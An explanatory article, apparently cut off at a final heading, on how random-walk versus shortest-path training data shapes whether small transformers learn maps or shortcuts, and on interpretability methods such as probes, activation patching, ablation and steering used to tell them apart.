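# How training data, from random walks to optimal demonstrations, shapes the algorithm a transformer learns

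## Training trajectories and the algorithms a model can learn from them

A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, or other symbols from a fixed list) and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Researchers also train transformers on routes through a city, moves in a board game or steps through a maze, because they know exactly what there is to learn in these small worlds and can check how much of it the network learned. Two networks of the same design, trained on the same world, can learn to predict moves by quite different internal methods. The method often correlates with whether the training data contains aimless wandering or efficient routes, but researchers still disagree about why.

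### How a transformer predicts

Most work on the internals of these networks uses the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may be 64 long in a toy network and tens of thousands long in a large one. This vector is the start of the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

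Each layer has two parts, attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions. At the current token, a head scores the earlier tokens for relevance, takes a weighted mix of information from them, and writes the mix into the current token's stream. The MLP transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer, a final step turns the stream into probabilities for the next token.

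Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the next-token loss. If the network gave probability *p* to the token that came next, the loss is −log₂ *p* bits, which is one bit when *p* is 1/2 and two bits when *p* is 1/4. The loss does not directly reward representing maps or positions, so any map the network learns is a by-product of learning to predict the next token.

### Same answers, different procedures

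The algorithm a model learned is the procedure its layers carry out to get from input to output. A model's outputs on the training data often don't show which procedure it uses. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to label strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Every valid training string was properly nested, and every invalid one had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a model could label them all correctly either by checking the nesting or just by counting. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same sort.

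The researchers then tested the networks on strings with equal counts but incorrect nesting, for which the two rules give different answers. Most networks either accepted nearly all of these strings, consistent with counting, or rejected most of them, consistent with checking nesting. A small third group classified them by their first symbol alone. That rule misclassifies half of the invalid training strings, so these networks can't have been relying on it for inputs like those in training. A network may therefore contain more than one procedure and use one of them only on unfamiliar inputs.

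Whether two procedures count as the same algorithm is partly a matter of choice. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reported that networks trained on clock-style addition, where 8 + 6 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial, use one of two methods depending on their width and the strength of their attention. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) then described both methods as versions of one more abstract algorithm. For routes and games, the useful rule is to count two procedures as different if they give different answers on at least one input.

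### From random walks to expert play

A trajectory is a sequence of moves through some world. Trajectories vary in how purposeful they are, from random walks, in which each move is drawn at random from the legal ones, to shortest paths from a start to a goal. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) built data sets of both kinds on the streets of Manhattan, and a third kind in between, called noisy shortest paths. To make these, they lengthened every street by a random amount, as traffic might, and found the shortest route through the altered city, repeating this for 50 different alterations. They did this partly because the shortest path between two points is always the same, which might limit a model's chances of learning the map.

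In board games, expert play corresponds to the shortest path, and games of random legal moves correspond to the random walk. The match is loose because strong players vary their moves and their goal, winning, does not appear in the record of the game. Every Manhattan sequence, by contrast, begins with an origin and a destination, although in the random walks the destination is only where the walk happened to stop.

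Several properties change together along this range. Random walks have more randomness per move than shortest paths. They also tend to have wider coverage, meaning that they contain a larger share of the world's places, moves and start-goal pairs. Their moves don't depend on a goal, and they can run to any length, while a shortest path ends when it reaches its goal. In the Manhattan data, the quantity differs too, with 4.7 billion tokens of random walks and 120 million of shortest paths. Comparing a model trained on random walks with one trained on shortest paths therefore tests all of these differences at once.

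### A worked example on a 4×4 grid

A four-by-four grid in which each node is connected to its neighbours to the north, south, east and west has 16 nodes and 24 connections, or edges. The 4 corner nodes have two legal moves each, the 8 other nodes along the sides have three, and the 4 central nodes have four. The total is 48 moves, twice the number of edges, because moves can go either way along each edge.

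On a random walk, the long-run share of time at a node is proportional to its number of neighbours, a standard result that Burda, Duda and colleagues (2010), in *The Various Facets of Random Walk Entropy*, review. The walk therefore spends 8/48 of its time in corners, 24/48 along the sides and 16/48 in the centre. A choice among *k* equally likely moves carries log₂ *k* bits of uncertainty, so the average is

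(1/6) × log₂ 2 + (1/2) × log₂ 3 + (1/3) × log₂ 4 ≈ 0.17 + 0.79 + 0.67 ≈ 1.63 bits per move.

No predictor can get its average loss on these moves below 1.63 bits, even with a perfect map. A predictor that ignores position and gives each direction a probability of 1/4 has a loss of 2 bits. Looking only at the previous move lowers this to about 1.97 bits, because turning straight back is always legal and happens a third of the time. Almost all of the possible reduction comes from working out which moves are legal at the current position, so a predictor needs to know the position, but representing a goal would not lower its loss.

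To keep predicting well, the predictor has to distinguish positions even when they have the same legal moves. For example, the two middle nodes on the north side have the same three legal moves, so treating them as one place wouldn't make the next prediction worse. But after a step west, one walk is in the corner and the other isn't, so their legal moves differ.

Random play pushes a model to learn about the board only where the legal moves depend on the position. They barely do in a version of Connect-4 described by Vafa and colleagues, in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. With columns 1,000 disks high, a predictor that ignores the board and gives every column a probability of 1/7 would still predict a legal move in more than 99% of positions, so random play in that game teaches a model almost nothing about the board.

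A shortest path on the same grid from the north-west corner to the south-east consists of three moves east and three moves south in some order. There are 20 such paths, and each uses 6 of the 24 edges. If the data contain all 20 equally often, the whole route carries log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits, or about 0.72 bits per move. With a fixed tie-breaking rule, such as "all east–west moves first", the position and goal determine the next move, so no uncertainty remains.

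To get these routes right, a predictor needs only the direction of the goal. It can follow a compass rule that moves towards the goal's column if the goal lies in another column, otherwise moves north or south towards the goal, and stops on arrival. This rule has to keep track of how far off the goal still is, but it contains no list of edges and never checks whether a move is legal. It doesn't have to on a complete grid, where a step towards the goal is always legal. On a street network with gaps and one-way streets, the same rule would soon produce a turn that doesn't exist.

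An even cruder procedure fits the same data. The model plans the whole route at the start (east, east, east, south, south, south) and then recites it, keeping count of the moves it has made. This gives the same moves as the compass rule on undisturbed routes, but not if something forces the second move to be south instead of east. The compass rule then continues east, east, south, south and arrives, whereas the recited route continues east, south, south, south, and its last move leaves the grid.

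The example also shows that data can have some of the properties from the previous section without the others. If the data include the fixed-rule route for each of the 240 ordered pairs of different nodes, they cover every node and, because neighbouring nodes are among the pairs, all 24 edges, without any randomness. The sequences still vary little. There are only 240 of them, they average under three moves, and a move east or west never follows a move north or south. Allowing every tie-break raises the number to 744, whereas there are more than 10⁶⁰ different 120-step random walks.

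If the start-goal pairs are restricted to the four corners, the fixed-rule routes never leave the outer ring, so the data omits half the edges and all four central nodes. Random walks can have equally poor coverage: if every walk starts in the same corner and lasts two steps, only 6 of the 16 nodes ever appear.

### Inductive bias

When several procedures fit the data, something other than the data must determine which one the model learns. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) defines a learner's inductive bias as the functions it tends to learn when it extrapolates from limited data. Every learner must have one. By the no-free-lunch theorem, if any function could have generated the data, no way of extrapolating beats any other on average, so a learner that does well on some problems does so because it favours the kind of function that solves them. A transformer's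 inductive bias comes from its architecture and from the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts its parameters.

The parentheses experiment shows that this leaning is hard to predict. Networks with one layer never learned the nesting rule, while networks with two or three layers learned either rule, depending partly on the random seed. Weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training and is often described as a preference for simplicity, made nesting more common in two-layer networks and counting more common in networks with one or three layers. Assuming that networks prefer the simplest rule therefore doesn't help much in predicting which one they will learn, because the simplest rule may change with the number of layers.

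In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to memorise the edges of a fixed graph, a set of nodes with connections between them. A network can do this with a lookup table of neighbours, or geometrically, by giving similar vectors to nodes that are close together in the graph. Both methods fit the training data equally well. On tiny graphs the lookup table took two training steps to form and the geometric arrangement about a hundred, yet the networks ended up with the geometric arrangement. This happened even when the researchers switched off weight decay and trained only on single edges, without any routes. They trace the effect in a much simpler network but leave the question open for transformers, and for now the term "inductive bias" often names the outcome without explaining it.

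### Maps in the weights and maps in the context

The Manhattan streets are the same in every training sequence, so a model can store them in its parameters as an in-weights map. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) describes a grid experiment in which the 16 nodes get new two-letter names in every sequence. What the model learned about "aq" and "px" in one sequence doesn't help it in the next, so it has to build an in-context map from the moves in its current input. Its parameters can hold only general knowledge, such as that going north, west, south, then east leads back to the start.

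Results may not carry over between graphs described in the input and graphs the network has memorised. Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied graphs made of separate arms running out from a centre, where the task is to give the route from the centre to the tip of a named arm. Transformers trained on next-token prediction fail even on tiny graphs when each input describes a new one. But Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that a network that has memorised the edges of a fixed graph can pick the correct first step on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, for arms whose full routes it never saw in training.

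The data can also influence which source of information a network uses. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences from a set of Markov chains, each defined by a table of the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. When the set contained few chains, the network memorised the tables and used the input only to identify the right one. When it contained many, the network estimated the probabilities from the input, which also worked for chains outside the training set.

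Success on an in-context task also doesn't prove that a network has a map. If a walk has already gone east from aq to px, the network can predict px the next time by copying. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave language models random walks on graphs in the prompt and found evidence that the models infer the graph's overall structure and copy local transitions in parallel.

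There are three competing views of why a model learns a map or a shortcut. The first is that exploration itself is responsible, because a model can predict random moves well only by tracking position, but can predict optimal routes with a simpler method. The second is that coverage and diversity matter, so expert routes would work as well as random walks if they covered enough of the world, or enough different worlds. The third is that the prediction task determines the outcome, because a model learns a map only if there is no easier way to guess the tokens it has to predict from the tokens just before them.

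## How to tell which algorithm a model has learned

To choose between these views, we need a way to tell whether a model has learned a map or a shortcut. Behavioural tests use only the model's outputs. They are easy to run and work on any model, but several procedures can pass the same test. Other tests read or change activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. These tests can tell more procedures apart, but each can also give misleading results.

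### Legal next moves

The simplest test gives the model part of a route or game and checks whether the next move it ranks highest is legal. A model that often fails isn't tracking the world, but a model can pass without tracking it. All three of the Manhattan models that Vafa and colleagues trained scored nearly 100%.

A model can pass a test of whether its predicted moves are legal without tracking the state of the game. In Connect-4 with columns 1,000 disks high, the state is the number of disks in each of the seven columns, from 0 to 1,000, so there are 1,001⁷ states. In 1,000⁷ of them, or about 99.3%, no column is full and every move is legal, so a predictor that ignores the board looks almost perfect.

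Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered all the rules of its world if, after every possible history, it gives non-zero probability to every legal move and no others. But when most states allow the same next moves, a model can come within 1% of that standard without distinguishing between any states.

### Compression and distinction

Looking several moves ahead can reveal differences between boards that have the same legal next moves. Suppose the first column has room for two more disks on board A and ten on board B, and the other columns are nearly empty on both. Both boards allow the same next moves, but dropping three consecutive disks into the first column is legal only on B. The same is true if legal moves in other columns come before the third disk.

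Vafa and colleagues call the set of these sequences the Myhill-Nerode boundary. The boundary between states q₁ and q₂ contains every sequence that is legal from q₁, illegal from q₂, and legal from both until its last move. The name comes from a 1950s theorem, which implies that if a finite-state world is described without redundant states, then for any two distinct states, at least one sequence is legal from one and illegal from the other.

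They built two tests on this idea. Sequence compression takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. Sequence distinction takes histories that lead to different states and checks whether the model tells them apart. If s₁ and s₂ are histories leading to q₁ and q₂, the model has a boundary of its own: the shortest continuations that it accepts after s₁ and rejects after s₂. The scores compare the two boundaries:

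recall = (continuations in the true boundary that the model accepts after s₁ and rejects after s₂) ÷ (all continuations in the true boundary)

precision = (continuations in the model's boundary that are legal from q₁ and illegal from q₂) ÷ (all continuations in the model's boundary)

Distinction uses both scores, but compression uses only precision because its true boundary is empty. Precision is then 1 if the model's boundary is also empty, and 0 if the model accepts any continuation after s₁ that it rejects after s₂.

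The predictor that ignores the Connect-4 board correctly gets a distinction recall of 0, but its compression precision is a perfect 1 because it treats all histories alike. Compression scores can also mislead for trained networks. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) tracked a small transformer as it learned from random walks through Manhattan. After 200 training updates, it scored 0.40 on compression, although only 1.8% of its rides stayed on real streets. After 300,000 updates, 95% of its rides did, but the compression score had risen only to 0.48. A good compression score is therefore informative only if the model also navigates well.

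A bad score on the compression test is also hard to interpret. Beckmann and colleagues took 146 pairs of histories from a larger random-walk model and used its activations to decode its location at the end of each history. The decoded intersection was correct in every case, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The errors arose later, during the long continuations. When they kept the histories fixed and only moved the goal further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

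Both tests also depend on a threshold for accepting a continuation, because a transformer never gives any token a probability of exactly zero. Vafa and colleagues required every token in the continuation to have a probability above ε = 0.01. For their random-walk model, raising ε from one in a million to 0.1 lowered compression precision from 0.99 to 0.16 and raised distinction recall from 0.11 to 1.00. They found no threshold at which any of their models did well on every score, which is more convincing than a result at a single ε.

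### Detours

In a detour test, the researcher overrides some of the model's moves and lets it continue from the resulting position. Vafa and colleagues gave each move a fixed probability of being replaced with another legal move, either a random one or the one the model ranked lowest. They always kept the destination reachable, and counted the routes that were still valid.

On a 4×4 grid, this test can distinguish a memorized route from the compass rule, but not the compass rule from a map, because the compass rule still works after any number of detours on a complete grid. Passing is better evidence of a map in a city with gaps and one-way streets, where the model needs information about which turns exist.

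A model may fail under repeated detours for more than one reason, because the detours create situations that were very rare in training. When Beckmann and colleagues forced the lowest-ranked legal move about three times out of four, almost a third of the resulting positions were at least 40 moves into a ride and still at least 20 moves from the goal, compared with 0.4% in ordinary random-walk rides. A single forced move disturbed the model's record of its position no more than one of its own moves did.

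If researchers can write down the candidate algorithms, they can compare the model's full probabilities with those of each candidate. Gibson and colleagues did this for their Markov chains with four ideal predictors, each of which either memorised or estimated the chain and used either single states or pairs of neighbouring states. They measured the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)), which is zero only if the two sets of probabilities agree. Half of the test sequences came from chains outside the training set, where a memorising predictor does badly. Researchers can learn little more than this from outputs alone, and the comparison can't separate two procedures that produce the same probabilities.

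### Reading activations

A probe is a small model trained to predict some property of the input from another network's activations. A linear probe for position on a grid computes

ŷ = Wh + b,

where h is the activation vector at one layer and token, ŷ is the predicted pair of coordinates, and W and b are numbers fitted to examples. If the probe works, the coordinates can be read from the activations by weighted sums.

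A probe's score needs a baseline, because even an untrained network preserves some information about its input. Beckmann and colleagues used a probe to predict the latitude of Manhattan intersections from a model's average activations at each one, and tested it on intersections left out of the fit. The probe explained 99% of the variation in latitude when it used the trained model's activations, and 53% when it used those of a randomly initialised model. Testing on held-out examples is just as necessary, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit chance patterns in its training examples.

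Even with both controls, a probe shows only that information is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes decodability as a correlational claim, which doesn't establish that the model depends on the information. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted probes for people's birth years in the language model Llama-2-7B, and for a hidden quantity in a toy transformer. Changing the activations along the directions found by the best-fitting probes had almost no effect.

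Their explanation starts with the weight that a probe gives to each independent direction of variation in the activations:

w = cov(z, f) / (σ² + λ/n).

Here z is the activation along that direction, f is the quantity to be predicted, σ² is the variance of z, n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. With no penalty, a direction that hardly varies has a very small denominator, so even a slight covariance with f gives it a very large weight. In the toy transformer, one such direction carried about 92% of the probe's squared weight. Held-out data revealed the problem in Llama, where the probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, but not in the toy transformer. In the toy transformer, the unpenalised probe predicted held-out sequences ten times better than a penalised probe, even though only the penalised probe steered the network.

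The opposite also happens. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, the count was hard to read from the activations at the objects' positions, yet changing those activations changed the answer. In the final layers, the count was easy to read there, but changing the activations did not affect the answer, apparently because the network no longer moved information from those positions to where it produced its answer.

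A simpler way to find a direction is to subtract averages. To represent intersection v, Beckmann and colleagues averaged the activations at all the moments when the taxi was there, giving c(v), and subtracted the overall average c̄:

u(v) = c(v) − c̄.

In the model trained on shortest paths, a fitted probe identified the intersection in 92% of held-out cases, while difference-of-means vectors identified it in only 54%. But when the researchers used each method's directions to move the taxi's apparent position, the difference-of-means vectors worked in 36% of cases and the probe's directions in 21%. Comparing two models by probe accuracy alone may therefore measure something that neither model uses.

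### Deleting, patching and steering

A causal intervention changes the activations and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. The bluntest version is deletion, or ablation. To find out how long a model goes on consulting the record of past moves, Baumgartner and colleagues set the vectors at all earlier direction tokens to zero at the input of one layer, and repeated this for every layer:

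hᵢ ← 0 for every earlier direction token i.

If deleting the record ruins the answer at early layers but does no harm from some layer onwards, the model has by then moved the information it needs elsewhere, perhaps into a stored position. If deletion does harm at every layer, the model is still using the record, as a path-dependent algorithm would.

Zero is an arbitrary choice, though. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for an activation, so accuracy may drop because the next layer receives an unusual input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) prefers to insert the average activation, or the activation from another input. These replacements are closer to the network's normal activations, and they delete only the information that varies between inputs.

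A null result can also mislead, because networks sometimes compensate for damage. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) named this self-repair. According to Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), the backup components in the Hydra Effect work restored about 70% of the lost contribution, so a deleted part can look far less important than it is.

Activation patching is more precise. The researcher runs the model on a source input, saves some activations, and inserts them while the model runs on a second input:

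h(second input) ← h(source input).

Two walks on a grid can differ in one move, so that one ends in a corner and the other in the centre. If patching a single vector from the corner walk into the centre walk makes the model predict the corner's legal moves, that vector carries the information the model needs about being in the corner.

Patching activations from a normal run into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted activations into a normal run tests whether the originals were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with logic gates. If the output needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks the output, but restoring only one does not fix it. If either A or B is enough, restoring one fixes the output, but corrupting only one does not break it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space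 Ablations* (2026) reaches a similar result for an idealised network, in which patching can show that a component is sufficient even though no single deletion changes the decision.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues found signs that copying and map-like inference work in parallel. In such a network, deleting the map might leave the answers intact, and a researcher who ran only that test would wrongly conclude that there was no map. Patching results hold only for the kinds of input tested, so a circuit found on short walks may not be the one the model uses on long ones.

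Steering adds a chosen vector instead of copying a whole activation. Beckmann and colleagues used it for a test they call teleportation. The taxi is at intersection X, one move from its goal. They subtract the vector for X and add the one for T, another intersection one move from the same goal, from which the taxi would have to turn a different way:

h ← h + α·u(T) − β·u(X).

In the large random-walk model, the next move after the edit was correct for T in 93% of 200 trials, compared with 8% when the edit used the vectors of random intersections and none without the edit. Success also depended on the strengths α and β. It was 77% when both were 1, 93% at 1.5 and 83% at 3, so a test at one badly chosen strength could understate what a model represents.

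Emneby and colleagues avoided choosing a strength in Llama by swapping only the component along a candidate direction v (a vector of length one) between two people:

h ← h + (v·h(source) − v·h(base)) v.

If v carries the birth year, the model's answer should move from the first person's decade towards the second's. The swap uses only values that the network produced along v. This reduces the risk, described in earlier work by Makelov and colleagues, that an unnatural activation may open a pathway the network otherwise never uses. Successful steering shows that a direction can control the output, which a probe doesn't show, but it doesn't prove that the network normally relies on that direction.

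Failed steering is even weaker evidence. Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection's vector, fed the small model a move, and checked whether the vector for the correct next intersection was among the five that grew most. Between 30,000 and 300,000 training updates, success fell from 59% to 32%, while a probe for the same street connections improved from 72% to 83%. They suspect the model had come to rely on several past positions, which the artificial test didn't include.

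### Tracing circuits

Deletion and patching can show that one component matters. Circuit tracing tries to recover the whole procedure by testing the connections between components. Gibson and colleagues treated their two-layer transformer as a graph with 23 connections. For each connection in turn, they replaced the vector passing along it with its average over 512 sequences, so the receiving component got

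x̃ = x − (x(source) − average of x(source))

instead of its usual input x. They measured the resulting change in the predictions by KL divergence and kept the connections whose importance, on a normalised scale, exceeded 0.25.

Testing connections one at a time can miss redundant ones, so they then removed all the discarded connections at once and checked whether the remaining circuit still gave similar predictions. They also added and removed single connections, and corrected three of their four circuits as a result. The circuit for memorising chains worked well with 32 chains. With 64 or 128, it performed poorly unless they added many more connections, so a small circuit no longer fully described the network.

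In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) traced a separate computation graph for each input to transformers that find paths. They changed individual attention weights to see which ones affected the answer, then changed parts of the input to see what information those weights depended on. They then checked whether the computation graph matched a hypothesised algorithm in which each node's vector stores the set of nodes reachable from it and each layer merges these sets. The method found this algorithm for almost all inputs in trained models but not in an untrained one, a necessary control because such a flexible search could find false matches. The method could still miss a second algorithm running alongside the first, and it requires so many runs of the model that they applied it only to small networks.

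### Comparing two training sets

To attribute a difference in algorithm to the data, researchers have to run the same test on both models. Baumgartner and colleagues deleted the past direction tokens in both kinds of model, but they scored the random-walk model on closing loops and the others on producing shortest paths. Producing a shortest path requires a goal and several correct moves, so the models' different reactions to the deletion might partly reflect the tasks. Researchers can still apply the same test at a different layer in each model. Beckmann and colleagues found that smaller random-walk models represent position in later layers than the large one, and they chose the best layer separately for each model.

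The models being compared should also match in size and training. Vafa and colleagues trained their Manhattan shortest-path model, which has 89 million parameters, until it began to overfit. Their noisy-shortest-path and random-walk models are closer to each other, with 1.5 billion parameters each. The noisy-shortest-path model trained for five passes through its data, or about 8.4 billion tokens counting repeats, and the random-walk model for one pass, or 4.7 billion tokens. Training length can matter more than size. A much smaller random-walk model trained for six passes through the same data completed 78% of Beckmann and colleagues' detour rides, compared with 63% for the large one.

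The lowest achievable loss depends on the training data. On the 4×4 grid, it is 1.63 bits per move for random walks and zero for shortest paths with a fixed tie-breaking rule. A fair comparison therefore matches models by how far each one's loss is above its own minimum.

Comparing training sets requires several models per set, because the random seed alone can change the outcome. Saparov and colleagues trained 14 networks for each graph size, varying only the seed, and on larger graphs only some of them learned the task. In every model, the success rate after an intervention should also be compared with the rate after the same edit along random directions of equal size and the rate with no edit. Without these controls, a model that is easier to disrupt in general will seem to depend more on whatever the researcher deleted.

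The distinction test can also favour models trained on random walks. A network trained only on shortest paths learns, correctly, that a legal turn away from the goal almost never comes next, so it may give that turn a probability below ε. The test then counts the street as one that the model rejects, even if the model represents it perfectly. A random-walk model avoids this because it gives every legal turn a substantial probability. Reading legal moves and positions from the activations, then intervening to check that the model uses them, is less prone to this bias.

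## The view that exploration builds maps and optimal paths build shortcuts

Baumgartner and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence that exploration itself leads to maps. They trained one network to predict random walks and two to find shortest paths, then examined all three. They argue that a model can predict random walks well only by tracking its position, whereas goal-directed data contain other regularities, such as routes that never double back or inputs that always have the same length. A model can fit such data with rules that fail once the regularities disappear. The same reasoning applies to random games of Othello or chess, where the legal moves depend on the board.

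Giving every grid new node names makes knowing the position more useful for prediction. On the plain 4×4 grid, it saves at most 0.37 bits per move compared with assigning each direction probability 1/4. With names, the model also has to predict where each move arrives. A 120-step walk on 16 nodes can reach at most 15 new nodes after the start, so at least 105 of its arrivals are returns. A predictor with a map can predict those nodes with certainty. One that stores only which names have appeared may have to choose among 15 of them, adding about 3.9 bits of loss each time.

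### What predicting random walks does to a network

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) examines the first half of this argument in a setting simple enough to solve exactly. A walker starts at the origin of an unbounded grid and takes 20 random steps, but only walks that finish at a fixed endpoint count. If the endpoint is the origin, the probability of each move is

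P(move) = ¼ × (1 − u·Δu/τ) × (1 − v·Δv/τ).

Here u = x + y and v = x − y describe the position, Δu and Δv are the changes a move makes to them (each +1 or −1), and τ is the number of steps left. If the walker is at (2, 0) after six steps, with 14 left, its next move is left with probability 33%, right with 18%, and up or down with 24% each. These probabilities depend only on the position and the number of steps left, so a predictor does not need the order of the earlier moves.

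Small transformers trained on the first eight moves of these walks reached the lowest possible loss. After the first attention layer, three numbers (the two coordinates, each divided by the step count, and the logarithm of the step count) accounted for 86% to 99% of the variation in their activations. The attention head gives all the moves so far roughly equal weight. The vectors it writes for opposite moves point in opposite directions, so a step left cancels a step right and the average gives the net displacement.

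The transformers also kept more information than they needed to predict the next move. In a version with obstacles, three positions allow the same two moves with the same probabilities, but the activations distinguished them.

These walks aren't quite exploration, because each one has to end at a set place. Without the endpoint, every direction on an unbounded grid would have a probability of 1/4 at every step, so position would be useless for prediction. Position becomes worth tracking when something constrains the walk, such as an endpoint or the edges of a grid. The architecture also matters. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time, reached the same loss without forming a separate set of coordinates.

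Baumgartner and colleagues took their grid world from earlier research on human memory. Later in that line of research, Spens and Burgess (2026, *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation*) trained a larger version of GPT-2 (an early OpenAI language model) from scratch on random walks through 100,000 3×3 grids, each with its own node names. The network could complete loops on grids it had never seen, including grids of other sizes. Nodes that were close together on a grid had similar activations, which was hardly true of a GPT-2 trained on ordinary text. But Spens and Burgess didn't train a network on shortest paths for comparison, so their results can't show that random walks are better.

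### Three models on a 4×4 grid

Baumgartner and colleagues did make that comparison. All three of their models use GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, and they trained each on one million examples.

The Foraging model learned to predict 120-step random walks, written as alternating node names and directions. SP-Hamiltonian was given a Hamiltonian walk, which visits all 16 nodes exactly once, followed by a start and a goal, and had to produce a shortest path between them. The researchers created SP-Random Walk by fine-tuning the trained SP-Hamiltonian model on the same task with random walks as the input. They made sure that each walk contained every node that a shortest path might include.

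Both shortest-path models were trained with loss masking, so only errors in the path counted towards the loss. A shortest path on this grid averages four nodes, so without the mask the walk in the input would have dominated training.

| | Foraging | SP-Hamiltonian | SP-Random Walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk in the input | random, 120 steps | Hamiltonian, 16 nodes | random, 10–50 steps |
| Loss counts errors in | the whole walk | the shortest path | the shortest path |
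| Batch size | 16 | 256 | 128 |
| Passes through the data | 2 | 12 | 12, then 20 more |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |

### How well they navigate

The Foraging model generalized well to unfamiliar problems. It got 98.3% of next steps right on 5×5 grids, which were larger than any in its training data. When a walk had visited every node and the last move led back to the start, the model always gave the starting node.

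SP-Hamiltonian scored 100% on its training task, but 0% when the input walk had any length other than 16. On 5×5 grids, it solved only 3.6% of problems that required crossing from one edge to the opposite edge. Those routes need four moves in the same direction, which is impossible on a 4×4 grid.

Fine-tuning helped a lot. SP-Random Walk stayed above 97% for walks of 10 to 50 steps. It averaged 42.2% on 5×5 grids and 17.4% on 6×6 grids. It solved 78% of the edge-to-edge problems, but only 28.6% of those with a goal more than six moves away, six being the longest distance on a 4×4 grid.

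These scores exaggerate the gap between the models, because a whole path is harder to get right than a single move. If errors on different moves were independent, a 78% score on four-move paths would mean about 94% accuracy per move, not far below the Foraging model's 98.3%. SP-Hamiltonian's 3.6% would still mean only about 44% per move.

The Foraging model also had a weakness, at intermediate numbers of steps. Its accuracy was 100% after two or three steps, fell to 71% at around 11, and rose above 96% beyond 30. (Accuracy here must mean choosing a legal move, since nobody can predict which way a random walk will turn.) Baumgartner and colleagues attribute the dip to a change of strategy. In their account, the model relies on a local rule about reversing its last move when it has seen few steps and uses a map when it has seen more, and its accuracy drops during the transition.

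Their descriptions of the local rule seem to conflict. In the main text it is a preference for going back, while an appendix glosses it as "don't go backwards". The formula settles the matter:

B = (score for reversing) − (average score for the other legal moves).

The scores are logits, the numbers that the model converts into probabilities. B was positive, at 0.114 after two or three steps and 0.029 after around 11, so the model favoured reversing, and the appendix is wrong to say the opposite. The circuit found in layer 1, which looks up the node before last, also fits this reading.

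The preference is also weaker than their phrase "high bias" suggests. A B of 0.114 makes reversing about 12% more likely than a typical legal alternative. An ideal predictor given only the last move would have a B of about 0.4 on this grid, because going back is the only move certain to be legal. Its B would fall to zero once it had determined its position, because all legal moves are then equally likely.

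So a model that predicted well at every stage would also have a shrinking bias, and the shrinkage alone doesn't show that the model switches between two methods. The dip is harder to explain, because a model that always went back would choose a legal move every time, at any context length. The dip may occur because the model's preference for going back, the safe move, fades before the walk has revealed where the edges of the grid are.

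### Coordinates inside the Foraging model

A linear probe recovered node coordinates from the Foraging model's activations more accurately with depth, explaining 15% of the variation in the coordinates at layer 1 and about 93% at layer 8. In the last two layers, nodes instead clustered by which moves they allow, which makes sense because the model's final output has to predict legal moves. Corners formed four clusters, nodes along the sides grouped by their shared directions, and the central nodes formed a single cluster.

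Baumgartner and colleagues also found that the probe's directions for x and y were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.04, and took this as a sign of a true Cartesian coordinate system. This is weak evidence, because GPT-2 small's vectors have 768 dimensions, and two random directions in such a space usually have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero.

A patching experiment showed how the model handles a single move. The researchers took the output of layer 1's attention at a direction token in one walk and inserted it at the direction token of another walk, which had a different last move and was on a grid with different node names. In 97.4% of 1,000 trials, the model then named the node that lay in the first walk's direction from the second walk's position. For instance, if the first walk had just gone north and the second east, the model named the node north of the second walk's position.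 In another 2.2% of trials, it named the node from the first walk. Layer 1 therefore encodes "go north" in a form that works on any grid, which a map-based method needs. But a method that looked up earlier moves in the record could use the same encoding, so the result doesn't establish that the model has a map.

The activations of the shortest-path models looked different. Baumgartner and colleagues used principal component analysis to plot the activations along the directions in which they varied most. SP-Random Walk had a noisy grid in its early and middle layers that collapsed into columns by layer 12. In SP-Hamiltonian, nodes on opposite sides of the grid's central horizontal axis had nearly identical representations in every layer. The researchers interpret this mirroring as a brittle form of compression that exploits the symmetry of Hamiltonian walks.

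Their examples of mirrored nodes are puzzling, because (0, 0) and (0, 2) are mirror images on a 3×3 grid but not on a 4×4 one. SP-Hamiltonian must also distinguish such nodes, or it couldn't have scored 100% on its own task. The information that separates them presumably lies in directions with too little variance to show up in the plots. They report probe scores only for the Foraging model, so a probe might have found coordinates in the other two models.

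### Deleting the direction tokens

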